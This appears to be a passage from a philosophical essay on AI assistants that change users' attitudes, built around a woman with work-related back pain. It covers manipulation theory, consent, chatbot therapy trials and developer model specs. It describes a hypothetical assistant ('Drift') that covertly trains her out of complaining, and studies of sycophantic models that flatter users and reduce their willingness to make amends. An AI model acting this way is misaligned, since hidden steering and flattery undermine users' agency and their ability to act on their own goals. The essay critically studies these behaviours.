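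| | Is the influence hidden? | Does it make her worse at responding to her reasons? | Is it indifferent to revealing reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Request* | No | Not if she knows her alternatives | Not if the assistant would have told her about reasons against it |
| *Offer* | No | Not if the explanation is accurate | Depends on why the assistant made the offer |
| *Drift* | Yes | Yes, since she loses sight of the letter | Yes |
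| *Thanks* | Yes, while it was happening | Yes | Yes |

*Offer* is the surprising entry in the last column. One assistant might explain the exercises because it is trained to give users an accurate picture of their options. Another might give the same explanation, word for word, because users who receive it are more likely to practise and then report minding their pain less. If a soothing falsehood had worked better, the second assistant would have told her that instead. On Klenk's account, only the second assistant is manipulating her, and she can't tell the two apart by reading the conversation.

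Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* argues that the account doesn't require intentions, so it can apply to software that has none. A website's design can serve a function that no designer intended, and we can ask what explains its influence without attributing a plan to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes less demanding answers: some philosophers say that such systems have only "manipulation-like" effects, and one could also trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. The system in the last section, which kept whatever phrases lowered its score, is indifferent in the functional sense, unless its training also rewards it for giving people good reasons.

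Klenk (2025), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, warns that generative AI makes it possible to manipulate people effectively, automatically and on a large scale. The remedy depends on the definition of manipulation. If influence is manipulative because it is hidden, developers can fix the problem by disclosing it, but if it is manipulative because of indifference, they also have to change what the system learns to do.

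### When she is grateful afterwards

In *Thanks*, the woman says in the third month that her back doesn't upset her as it used to. The assistant tells her everything it did. She laughs and thanks it, because she is sleeping properly for the first time in years. Insisting that anything went wrong may seem meddlesome.

Her gratitude is real evidence that her nights have improved, but much weaker evidence that the assistant was entitled to act as it did, because people can be glad of a result without approving of the method. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He may well have acted rightly on balance, but it would still have been better to find an honest way of helping. Irving also has an excuse that the assistant lacks, because he was helping Tonya keep to a decision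 she had already made, whereas the assistant worked against the woman's decision.

Suppose, though, that she approves of the method too. The assistant may have produced this approval along with her acceptance. If she has become more accepting in general, she will more readily accept having been tricked. Even if only her attitude to the ache has changed, the unsent letter about it now seems a small loss to her, so she sees little wrong in a trick that only kept her from sending it.

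We can use Bayes's rule, a formula for updating probabilities in light of new evidence, to work out how much such effects weaken the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before hearing from her we think she was equally likely to have agreed or refused if the assistant had asked her at the start.

| | Chance of thanks if she would have agreed | Chance of thanks if she would have refused | Chance she would have agreed, given thanks | Chance she would have agreed, given a complaint |
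|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her judgement is unaffected | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| The treatment also made her readier to approve | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |

If her judgement is unaffected, her thanks should raise our confidence from 50% to 82% (90 divided by the sum of 90 and 20). If the treatment has made her readier to approve, her thanks should raise it only to 54%, because she would probably have thanked the assistant either way. A complaint is still quite informative, since it comes from someone who objects despite the treatment, but there will be few of them. If half of all users would have refused and the treatment affects them all like this, only one in eight will complain, and a developer who counted complaints would badly underestimate how many people had been treated against their will.

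Beth would say yes if we asked whether, on reflection, she is happy to be someone who approves of this, and yes to any further question of this kind. But Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination or manipulation may have produced those desires too. Hyun instead looks at whether a person's values have a history free of coercion and manipulation, which here means examining what the assistant did.

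Accepting an ache could plausibly make people somewhat more accepting of whoever caused it, since focusing on the breath weakened people's guilt in Hafenbrack's experiments even though the breath had nothing to do with what they had done. How far this happens is an empirical question. If acceptance training left people as quick as ever to object to deception, her thanks would count for more.

### Asking earlier, or asking someone unaffected

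The obvious fix is to ask for her consent first. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove his craving has chosen a method that works without giving him reasons, and few people would call that manipulation. The woman could even consent to something like *Drift* by telling the assistant to steer her away from brooding on her back without announcing it each time. But her consent covers only what she had in mind. She could agree to brood less without agreeing to forget the letter, so an assistant that relied on her consent would need to have warned her that brooding less might lead her to forget it.

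Another repair is to ask for her approval on a matter where the treatment hasn't changed her attitude. The assistant can't ask her as she was before the treatment, but it can ask about using the same method on something she still cares about strongly. For example, would she want an assistant to change her view of her marriage this way without telling her? If that idea horrifies her but she is serene about her back, it is reasonable to suspect that the treatment explains her serenity. Her answer isn't conclusive, because she could also have good reasons for treating the two differently.

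A third possibility is to let her reverse the change. Frankfurt's delighted addict would have his craving even if he hated it, but if the woman can go back to minding her pain and chooses not to, her acceptance depends at least partly on her wanting it. However, someone who has come to accept things has little motive to look for the way back. The assistant would learn more by stopping its influence until she minds the pain somewhat again, as tends to happen after therapy, and then asking her whether she wants the change.

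The state she returns to can also bias her judgment. Lying awake with an ache she can't stand, she might agree to nearly anything that promised sleep. If she approves of the change both when she is calm and when she is suffering, her approval is much better evidence than approval from either state alone. If the two answers conflict, we again have to decide which self's evaluation should count.

### Choosing a state she has never been in

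Advance consent also assumes that a person can judge beforehand what she is agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can do this for some choices. Her best-known example, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, is the chance to become a vampire. To choose rationally, a person would need to know how good it is to live as a vampire, which she can learn only by becoming one. Other vampires may tell her that they love it, but because they are vampires now, they might say so regardless.

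The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that Paul means two kinds of change. Tasting durian for the first time teaches a person what it tastes like and whether she enjoys it. Becoming a parent can also change what she cares about most. Deep acceptance might change the woman in both ways. After nine years of fighting the ache in her back, she may have no idea what it is like to feel it and want nothing to be different. If she reached that state, she might also stop caring about some of the things that make her hesitate now.

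Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can estimate the value of an experience they have never had. The woman could look at how people with similar backs and similar doubts fared after a course. Paul thinks their testimony can't convey what an experience is like or how a person will value it, but it might be enough for her to decide sensibly whether to take the risk. In *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, Cath points out that a person can know partly what something is like. This reduces the problem considerably for ordinary acceptance training, since she already knows what it is like to forget the ache during a film, and one ten-minute exercise would give her a small sample of what the training offers. She is in a worse position to judge what the Buddha's disciple feels, or what the meditator felt when he calmly watched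 images of his friends dying.

Sampling has its own danger. Suppose the assistant lowers how much she minds her pain from 80, five points at a time, and asks at each stage whether she would like to continue. She agrees ten times and reaches 30. She consented to every step, but the earlier steps helped to shape each decision after the first, and when she was at 80 she agreed only to try 75. If she had written down at the start what she wanted to keep, such as her plan to ask for lighter duties, she could compare each stage with that as well as with the previous stage.

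Even if she could foresee everything, it would still be an open question whether her current preferences or her later ones should decide, as Sebo and Paul (2019) note in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*. She may know that she would end up content with that job and still not want to become someone who is content with it.

### Influence that nobody can avoid

A defender of working on attitudes can object that this sets too high a standard. Every conversation shapes how people feel. If the assistant asks about her pain, she may dwell on it, and if it doesn't, she may feel ignored. It has to mention either the exercise or the letter first. Doctors have the same problem. They have to describe an operation somehow, and patients are more likely to choose it when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate.

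Cyr takes this thought further in defence of Frankfurt, using a story by Greg Egan. Surgeons replace a man's damaged brain tissue with a substitute modelled on the brains of 4,000 dead men, and he can adjust his own tastes as if by moving a slider. He falls in love with a woman partly because he has set himself to do so, and worries that the choice wasn't his. Later he reflects that everyone's character comes from ancestors, parents and chance. Cyr agrees, and argues that if acting from a character we didn't control made freedom impossible, nobody could ever become free, because nobody controls the character they start life with.

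This is a good reason not to demand that the woman's attitudes be free of outside influence, but it doesn't excuse *Drift*. A small child has no settled values for her upbringing to override, whereas the woman had a view about her own pain and a plan based on it, and the assistant bypassed both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the appeal to inevitability with a story about Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway carriage so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He uses the crowding as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, which he could have avoided doing.

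Autonomy also doesn't explain everything that is wrong with manipulation. Sarah Buss argues that it explains rather little, because people who have been manipulated still make their own choices, and because sensible people welcome some manipulation, notably in romance. One can reply that *Drift* makes the woman less able to reach a goal she chose for herself, which is a loss of autonomy. But if Buss is even partly right, premise (5) is too weak. An assistant might leave the woman's power of choice intact and still treat her mind as a mechanism to be operated, which many philosophers consider a wrong in itself.

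Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as the vice of influencing other people too much, and contrasts it with the vice of influencing them too little, such as by holding back advice that might help or letting a drunk guest drive home. An assistant that never mentioned acceptance, for fear of undermining autonomy, would have this second vice. The woman may never have heard that people can learn to fight their pain less, and not telling her would leave her less informed, which by Sumner's standard would also make her attitude less authentic.

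So the assistant has good reason to bring the subject up, as it does in *Offer*. If she says she would rather stay annoyed until the new duties come through, it can help her with the letter. Raising the exercises again every evening would be nagging, which many philosophers also count as manipulation even though it is done openly.

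## What conversational AI does to its users' attitudes now

The woman with back pain can already talk to a chatbot, and it might affect her in several ways. It might change a belief, for example by persuading her that her employer would refuse lighter duties. It might change her mood, so that she goes to bed less anxious. Or it might change how she takes her situation, so that she minds the ache and the job less while her beliefs stay the same. Any of these changes could keep her from sending the letter to her employer. Researchers have studied chatbots' effects on mood and belief a good deal, but have hardly studied their effects on how users take their own situation.

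### Chatbots that deliver therapy

Developers build therapy chatbots partly because therapists are scarce. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider in the United States. In that trial, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to a waiting list or to Therabot, a chatbot trained on material from psychotherapy and cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), users' depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, their anxiety by 31% and their concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. Some users would have improved without a chatbot, so these percentages overstate its effect. The researchers also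 warned that, without a clinician's oversight, such systems can become dangerous to people in a crisis.

A later trial is more relevant to the argument because its chatbot, Kai, teaches ACT and mindfulness along with several other methods. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 distressed university students in Israel to twelve weeks of Kai, group therapy or a waiting list. The table shows average scores before and after.

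| Measure | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–21) | 7.2 → 6.3 | 7.5 → 8.7 | 7.5 → 8.7 |
| Depression (0–27) | 7.6 → 6.7 | 8.2 → 7.9 | 7.9 → 8.9 |
| Well-being (0–100) | 54.9 → 61.4 | 52.4 → 53.1 | 53.0 → 50.4 |
| Life satisfaction | 28.0 → 29.0 | 27.8 → 27.8 | 27.8 → 26.3 |

Kai's advantage over the waiting list on anxiety was about two points, but only 0.9 points of that came from its users improving. The rest came from students on the waiting list getting worse. The students in group therapy became just as anxious as those on the waiting list, which is odd for a treatment and makes group therapy a weak comparison. Still, most of Kai's advantages remained three months later among the 64% of students who completed that follow-up.

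Life satisfaction is the trial outcome closest to how people take their own situation. A student could become more satisfied because she had made friends or changed course, or because the same life bothered her less. None of the trial's five main outcomes distinguishes these causes, and because Kai mixes acceptance with other methods, nobody can tell what acceptance contributed. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), which seems to describe the same trial, reports that students who felt a stronger bond with Kai used it more and improved more. This is a correlation, and students may have felt closer to Kai because they were improving.

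Two smaller trials make it less clear that therapy chatbots help because of the therapy they deliver. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomised 185 adults to a chatbot that delivered solution-focused therapy, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with assessments alone, and did not differ significantly from each other. ChatGPT may give fairly good therapy unprompted, or much of the benefit may come from having something attentive to talk to. In the other trial, *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, researchers offered the chatbot Wysa to some patients waiting for therapy in London. Depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it, though only 76 people took part and 30 dropped out.

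In 2023, Sun and colleagues ran a narrower test of a chatbot built around mindfulness, with 107 participants. *The Emerging Roles of AI in Self-Directed Stress Management*, a systematic review, reports that users tended to agree that the conversations had reduced their stress (about 3.6, where 3 was neutral). They also became more confident about being physically active despite most kinds of obstacle, although in some cases the control group was more confident still. But the chatbot combined mindfulness with other methods, and the confidence ratings don't measure whether people exercised.

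### A trial that also measured what people did

In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) recruited 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress and gave half of them free access to Mindsurf, an app with a conversational agent trained in cognitive behavioural therapy. Over six months, access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations. Women with access also slept better, missed less work and scored higher on an index of behaviours that included exercising, going out and looking after themselves.

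The women with the app were 35% more likely to have attended psychotherapy in the previous month, the opposite of what we would expect if feeling better made people passive. The increase was concentrated among women who had been more distressed at the start. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the app made therapy more useful or easier to manage. This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can relieve distress without keeping people from getting help.

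The trial is weaker evidence about an assistant that only teaches acceptance. Cognitive behavioural therapy encourages people to take up activities that improve their mood, and Mindsurf recommended setting boundaries with others as well as breathing exercises. The women therefore had help with both their actions and their attitudes, so the trial can't show what either kind of help would have done alone.

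Some of the behaviours are also ambiguous. If the woman in the warehouse missed fewer shifts, she might be recovering, or she might be putting up with a job that was still injuring her back. The index counted raising one's voice in anger on fewer days as an improvement. It usually is, but a woman who stopped shouting at a husband who mistreated her would score the same as one who stopped shouting at her children.

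Most women hardly used the app after the first few weeks. Fewer than 10% were still active at six months, and average use over the whole period was about four hours. Yet the benefits lasted, and giving some of the women three more months of access increased their use but didn't improve their outcomes. Four hours is much less time than someone would spend with an assistant they talked to every evening, so the trial can't rule out effects that build up slowly.

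Other researchers have shown that behaviour can be measured. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025) planned to record 285 people's self-care as well as their well-being. But self-care is also directed at oneself, so measuring it doesn't show whether people tried to change a harmful job. *AI-Guided Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression and Anxiety*, a 2026 review, also notes that most studies of therapy chatbots are short and depend on self-reports.

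### Flattery and making amends

The clearest experiments on harm concern sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common it was. They gave eleven models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Some of those models, such as GPT-4o, are now well behind current ones, and newer models may flatter less. How an affirming reply affects the person who reads it depends less on which model wrote it.

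In two of three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people imagined they had written a post and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what the writer had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model set up to be sycophantic or not. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were after sycophantic replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
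|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to AI or a human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smallest for people's own conflicts, but eight exchanges with a chatbot still changed people's willingness to apologise or try to put things right by about half a point. When people wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply and 50% after a sycophantic one. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it still influenced them. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again after receiving them, so a system trained on users' ratings would learn to give such replies.

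This comes close to acquiescence, since many of these people had reason to mend a relationship and could have tried. But they became less willing to try because they thought they had less to apologise for, which is a change of belief. The experiments don't show whether they minded the quarrel less. They also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as support, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise rather than flattery making them less willing.

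Exploratory analyses suggest that the sycophantic replies had their effect partly because they were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Similarly, in the meditation experiments on guilt, people made more amends when the exercise directed their attention to others. An assistant comforting a user who feels guilty might avoid some of the harm by also asking how the other person is doing.

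A chatbot built for couples' problems may do better. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (2025), Vowels, Vowels and colleagues randomly assigned 258 people to one session with the chatbot or to a writing task about rethinking a conflict. They found improvements on 13 of 14 outcomes, including relationship satisfaction and communication. Most of these outcomes are again reports of how people felt about a relationship.

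Sycophancy tends to strengthen whatever view the user brings, so it doesn't push everyone towards accepting things. A sycophantic assistant would probably agree with the woman if she said her employer was exploiting her, and might make her angrier. It would probably also agree if she said that asking for lighter work was pointless. Only the second reply would make her more acquiescent. Cheng's experiments didn't include people like her.

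### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often such things happen outside the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of them in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, Claude's maker. The team used Claude models to classify the private conversations so that nobody had to read them.

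"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Since a conversation seldom reveals what someone really values, the paper mostly measures the *potential* for each of these. Severe potential for distorting beliefs, as when the assistant confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

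Evidence that the harm had happened was rarer. For beliefs, it appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample. Some of these users had adopted conspiracy theories that the assistant endorsed, and had ended relationships or confronted people as a result. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it ("it wasn't me," one said).

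Most of these people erred by doing too much. The assistant told users that a partner was toxic and that they deserved better, and some of them ended the relationship. Talking them into staying with a bad partner might have done as much harm, but that harm would have been harder to detect. The signs that Sharma and colleagues looked for include regret and actions based on false beliefs, and someone who has stopped objecting to her job, for example, shows neither.

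The method would also miss a case like *Drift*, where the assistant's tone gradually trains the woman out of complaining. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, and no single evening of *Drift* looks alarming. They found no cases where a user's value judgements had clearly become distorted, but they caution that people can lose touch with their values for years before noticing.

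Their data do support the worry about what systems learn from users. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval was well below average when users had visibly acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. So developers can use ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but not harm that users are pleased with. Developers also train assistants using models that predict which answers people prefer. The researchers tested one such model and found that it neither favoured nor penalised disempowering answers much.

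### Companions and persuasion

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on dependence and persuasion. Some AI companions, chatbots designed to be a friend or partner, now have tens of millions of users. Several studies associate heavy use with more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Other studies find that chatbots reduce loneliness, or have no measurable effect on dependence or social health. Lonely people may use companions more, which would produce some of the associations with heavy use even if the companions did no harm. In the trial of Kai, students with high loneliness used the chatbot about twice as much as those with low loneliness.

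OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week. That is about a million people, based on the 700 million weekly users that Bengio and colleagues cite. Attachment isn't necessarily bad for them, and someone who depends on a chatbot isn't necessarily acquiescent, since she might rely on it to help her complain to her landlord.

Loneliness may be the most likely place to find real acquiescence, because it is painful, other people can often relieve it, and the pain is part of what makes a person look for them. An AI companion could make solitary evenings pleasant enough that a man stops accepting invitations, or it could give him the confidence to accept more of them. The studies that find less human contact among heavy users are consistent with the first possibility, but confirming it would require showing that the companion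 made loneliness easier to bear and that users gave up on company for that reason.

The evidence on persuasion is stronger, but it concerns beliefs. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,242 people answered trivia questions. Talking to an AI shifted their beliefs about the right answer by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for talking to another person. In another experiment, 1,506 people wrote about social media with an AI that made slanted suggestions. Their own views moved 13 points towards the slant, and fewer than 30% noticed it. This is a good example of influence people can't see, though it lasted five minutes and concerned a subject most of them probably didn't care about deeply.

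There is little evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or especially effective in ordinary life. One reason may be that people hear competing views, which limits the effect of any single source. Competing views protect political opinions better than they would protect the woman's attitude to her pain, since an assistant may be the only one who talks with her about it at eleven at night. The latest research that Bengio and colleagues review suggests that longer and more personal conversations are more persuasive.

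In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a 2026 survey, about 80% of people who used chatbots for mental health found the conversations helpful, and 11% had had a bad experience, with sycophancy among the complaints. But a survey like this can't detect acquiescence, because a user who has been soothed out of solving a problem may well call the conversation very helpful.

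### A study that would measure acquiescence

None of these studies took people with a problem they could change, made them mind it less, and checked whether they still tried to change it. Researchers could do this with people like the woman in the warehouse, by recruiting workers whose back pain gets worse with lifting and who have never asked for different duties. An occupational health adviser could confirm that lighter work is realistically available to each of them, because accepting a job that nobody can change is not acquiescence.

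The researchers would then randomise these workers to one of four assistants, all using the same model for the same number of evenings:

- The *soothing* assistant teaches acceptance exercises and responds kindly to complaints.
- The *solving* assistant helps people write to their employer, find treatment and prepare for difficult conversations.
- The *combined* assistant does both.
- The *comparison* assistant talks about something unrelated, such as films.

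Without the comparison group, if few soothed workers acted, it would be unclear whether soothing had held them back or they had only lacked help writing a letter. The soothing assistant would also have to avoid suggesting that employers usually refuse. Otherwise the study would test persuasion, for which Bengio and colleagues already have plenty of evidence.

Participants would rate the intensity and unpleasantness of their pain, and how much they mind it, at the start, after three months and after a year. They would also estimate how likely their employer is to agree to a request. The researchers would record whether people had asked for lighter duties or sought treatment, and check work rotas for changes. This would help distinguish workers who have stopped minding their pain from those who have lost hope of being heard and those whose backs have improved.

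The soothed workers would probably report less distress than the group that talked about films. Their actions would then show what kind of relief it was.

| Requests for lighter duties among soothed workers | Most likely meaning, if beliefs about the employer and the pain's intensity stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Fewer than in the comparison group | Soothing led to acquiescence |
| About the same | Soothing gave relief at no cost to action |
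| More | Feeling calmer helped people act |

The difference between the combined and solving groups may matter even more to developers, because most assistants will offer both kinds of help. Suppose 40% of workers ask for lighter duties with the solving assistant and 30% with the combined one. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 360 people in each of the four groups, before allowing for dropouts. That total of 1,440 is smaller than the sample Angelucci and colleagues recruited.

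Leaving people in a harmful job for the sake of an experiment would be hard to justify, so the researchers should give everyone a leaflet about their right to ask for changes and offer all the groups the solving assistant afterwards. The leaflet might prompt some soothed workers to act, which would make any acquiescence harder to detect, but a difference that appeared despite this would be more convincing.

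## Rules for when a system may work on attitudes

Developers have to decide how an assistant should answer the woman with back pain without waiting for a study of soothed warehouse workers. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document about how they want their models to behave, and two groups of researchers proposed new aims for alignment in 2026. All of these texts have implications for her case, though none is about accepting pain.

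### What developers want from their models

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI did so because more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. The woman's request is one of these situations, since she asks for help without saying what kind.

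The revised Spec has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Relief from distress isn't one of the five, though care includes attending to people's circumstances. An assistant following the Spec could teach the woman acceptance because she wanted to learn it, but would have little basis for aiming mainly to calm her.

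Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to her case. According to the passage, a model that takes instructions literally or seeks immediate approval fails people in situations they didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their agency. The model may therefore raise things a person has overlooked and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. *Offer*, in which the assistant explains the exercises and the woman decides, fits this well, but *Drift*, in which it quietly trains her out of complaining, does not.

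The passage gives the example of an angry email that the user might regret sending. The woman's letter to her employer may be angry too, and the assistant could reasonably suggest that she sleep on it, but she might then never send it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An example in which calming down was a mistake would have been more useful here.

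The revision also covers how a model uses its memories of a user. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a model shouldn't treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and must never let preferences it infers override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. If the woman asks for a breathing exercise on one bad evening, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she always wants soothing. If she asks how her earlier conversations have affected its answers, it should tell her fully and accurately, though this protects her only if she thinks to ask.

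When a business builds a product on OpenAI's models, its instructions outrank those of its users. Suppose the warehouse gives its staff a wellness app whose maker has told the model to teach relaxation and avoid the subject of work duties. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, gives such businesses wide latitude, on the grounds that those with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market. That competition does little to protect a worker whose employer chose the app. The same version has a red line against using the models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy", and Mowshowitz reports that the red lines are unchanged. An app built to keep workers from asking for lighter duties would probably cross it, but one that specialised in relaxation might not, even if the workers behaved the same way.

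A good rule also has to work in practice. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's Spec, models shouldn't say what they think people want to hear, but also that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. So the woman may still get a sycophantic answer.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action. The woman's request falls well outside Anthropic's hard constraints, so Claude's answer would depend mostly on its judgment. An assistant of good character should notice when calming her no longer helps, even if no rule describes the situation. The disadvantage is that good character is hard to check. An outsider can see whether an assistant mentioned the letter, but can't easily tell whether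 a soothing reply came from kindness or from training that rewarded soothing replies.

### Aiming at flourishing

*Positive Alignment*, whose sixteen contributors include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. It uses the term "attractors" for patterns of behaviour that a model tends to settle into. Safety training pushes models away from bad attractors such as sycophancy and manipulation. The paper proposes creating good attractors as well, through the choice of training data, later training and tests of whether models help people flourish.

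Flourishing here includes physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. This makes it harder to game than a suffering score, because it covers the state of the woman's back as well as her peace of mind. But several of these goods are partly attitudes, and the proposal leaves open how to weigh the goods against each other. If her back got worse while her life satisfaction rose, a developer would still have to decide whether she was flourishing. A stable pattern also isn't necessarily a good one, since an assistant could settle into soothing people as easily as into helping them.

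The paper guards against paternalism mainly by having users decide what the system should aim for. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them act on their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals. The woman could tell the assistant to help her protect her back even on evenings when she would rather not think about it. The assistant would then have good reason to bring up the letter when she asked for a breathing exercise.

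This works less well when the guidance changes the goals themselves. If acceptance led her to give up on lighter work, an assistant that dropped the subject would still be following her goals. The paper also recommends having many centres of oversight instead of one, and letting communities adapt systems to their own values. That would stop a single company from imposing its idea of a good life on everyone. But a warehouse could count as a community, and its managers might be the people who adapt the system.

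### Limiting influence

Constructive alignment, Kanwal and Tran's proposal, sets limits on inner conflict and later regret. Those limits offered the woman little protection, but the proposal also has three requirements that apply more directly to her case.

*Bounded influence* compares what a person wants with what she would have wanted under a baseline, such as minimal intervention by the system. Kanwal and Tran apply it to preferences, but it extends easily to how much she minds her pain. If *D*(*t*) is the distance between the two at time *t*, the system must satisfy

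*D*(0) + *D*(1) + … + *D*(*T*) ≤ *B*, and *D*(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every *t*

where *B* is a budget for total influence and *δ* is a cap on the distance at any one time. Suppose the woman would have stayed at 80 without the assistant, but with it her minding falls by five points a week for ten weeks and then stays at 30. The distances 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 add up to 275. Every later week adds another 50, so a budget of 500 runs out in week 15, although the assistant has done nothing further to her. A lasting benefit uses up the budget as fast as a lasting harm.

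Kanwal and Tran describe *δ* as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far she can ever be from the baseline. With a baseline of 80 and *δ* at 20, she could drop to 60 overnight but could never reach 55, even over ten years. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each week with the week before.

The choice of baseline also matters a great deal. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. If the baseline were a good therapist who would have brought the woman to 40, the assistant that brought her to 30 would have moved her only ten points too far.

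*Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences not be expected to grow, so the assistant couldn't make her more pessimistic about her employer than the facts warrant. It could still carry out *Drift*, because everything it told her in that case was true. The limit on influence might rule out *Drift* if someone could estimate how much she would otherwise have minded.

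*Empowerment under uncertainty* means that a system that is unsure what someone wants should favour keeping her options open. This usually favours sending the letter, since she can still turn down lighter duties if her employer offers them. But if she could lose her job for complaining, sending the letter might close off more options than it opens.

Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the distance measure, the size of the limits and the baseline undecided. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or violence. For example, someone who has learned to put up with abuse may need the system to influence them more than the limit allows. Someone has to decide whose preferences reflect harm, because the formulas can't determine this.

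### Four rules and four people

The published positions suggest different rules without quite stating any of them. Here are four candidates:

- *Attitudes first.* The assistant's main goal is to reduce how much people mind their experiences.
- *On request.* It works on an attitude only when the person asks it to.
- *Causes first.* It works on the cause of the distress, and on attitudes only where the cause can't be changed.
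- *Information only.* It never makes an attitude its goal, but it can tell people that acceptance exists and what it involves.

We can test these rules on four cases. A man has nerve pain that no available treatment relieves. A student has stomach pain from an ulcer that tablets would probably cure, but she hasn't seen a doctor. A mother lost her daughter four months ago. A cook works for a head chef who screams at him and throws pans.

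| Rule | The man with nerve pain | The student with an ulcer | The grieving mother | The cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attitudes first* | Helps him | May calm her and leave the ulcer | Can't tell numbness from acceptance | May help him put up with abuse |
| *On request* | Fails him if he has never heard of acceptance | Fails her if she asks only for calm | Usually right | Fails him if he asks only for calm |
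| *Causes first* | Right once someone has established that treatment won't work | Right, unless fear keeps her from the doctor | Turns to her attitude too quickly | Right if he sets the pace |
| *Information only* | Too little if it excludes practice | Right | Can be cold | Mostly right |

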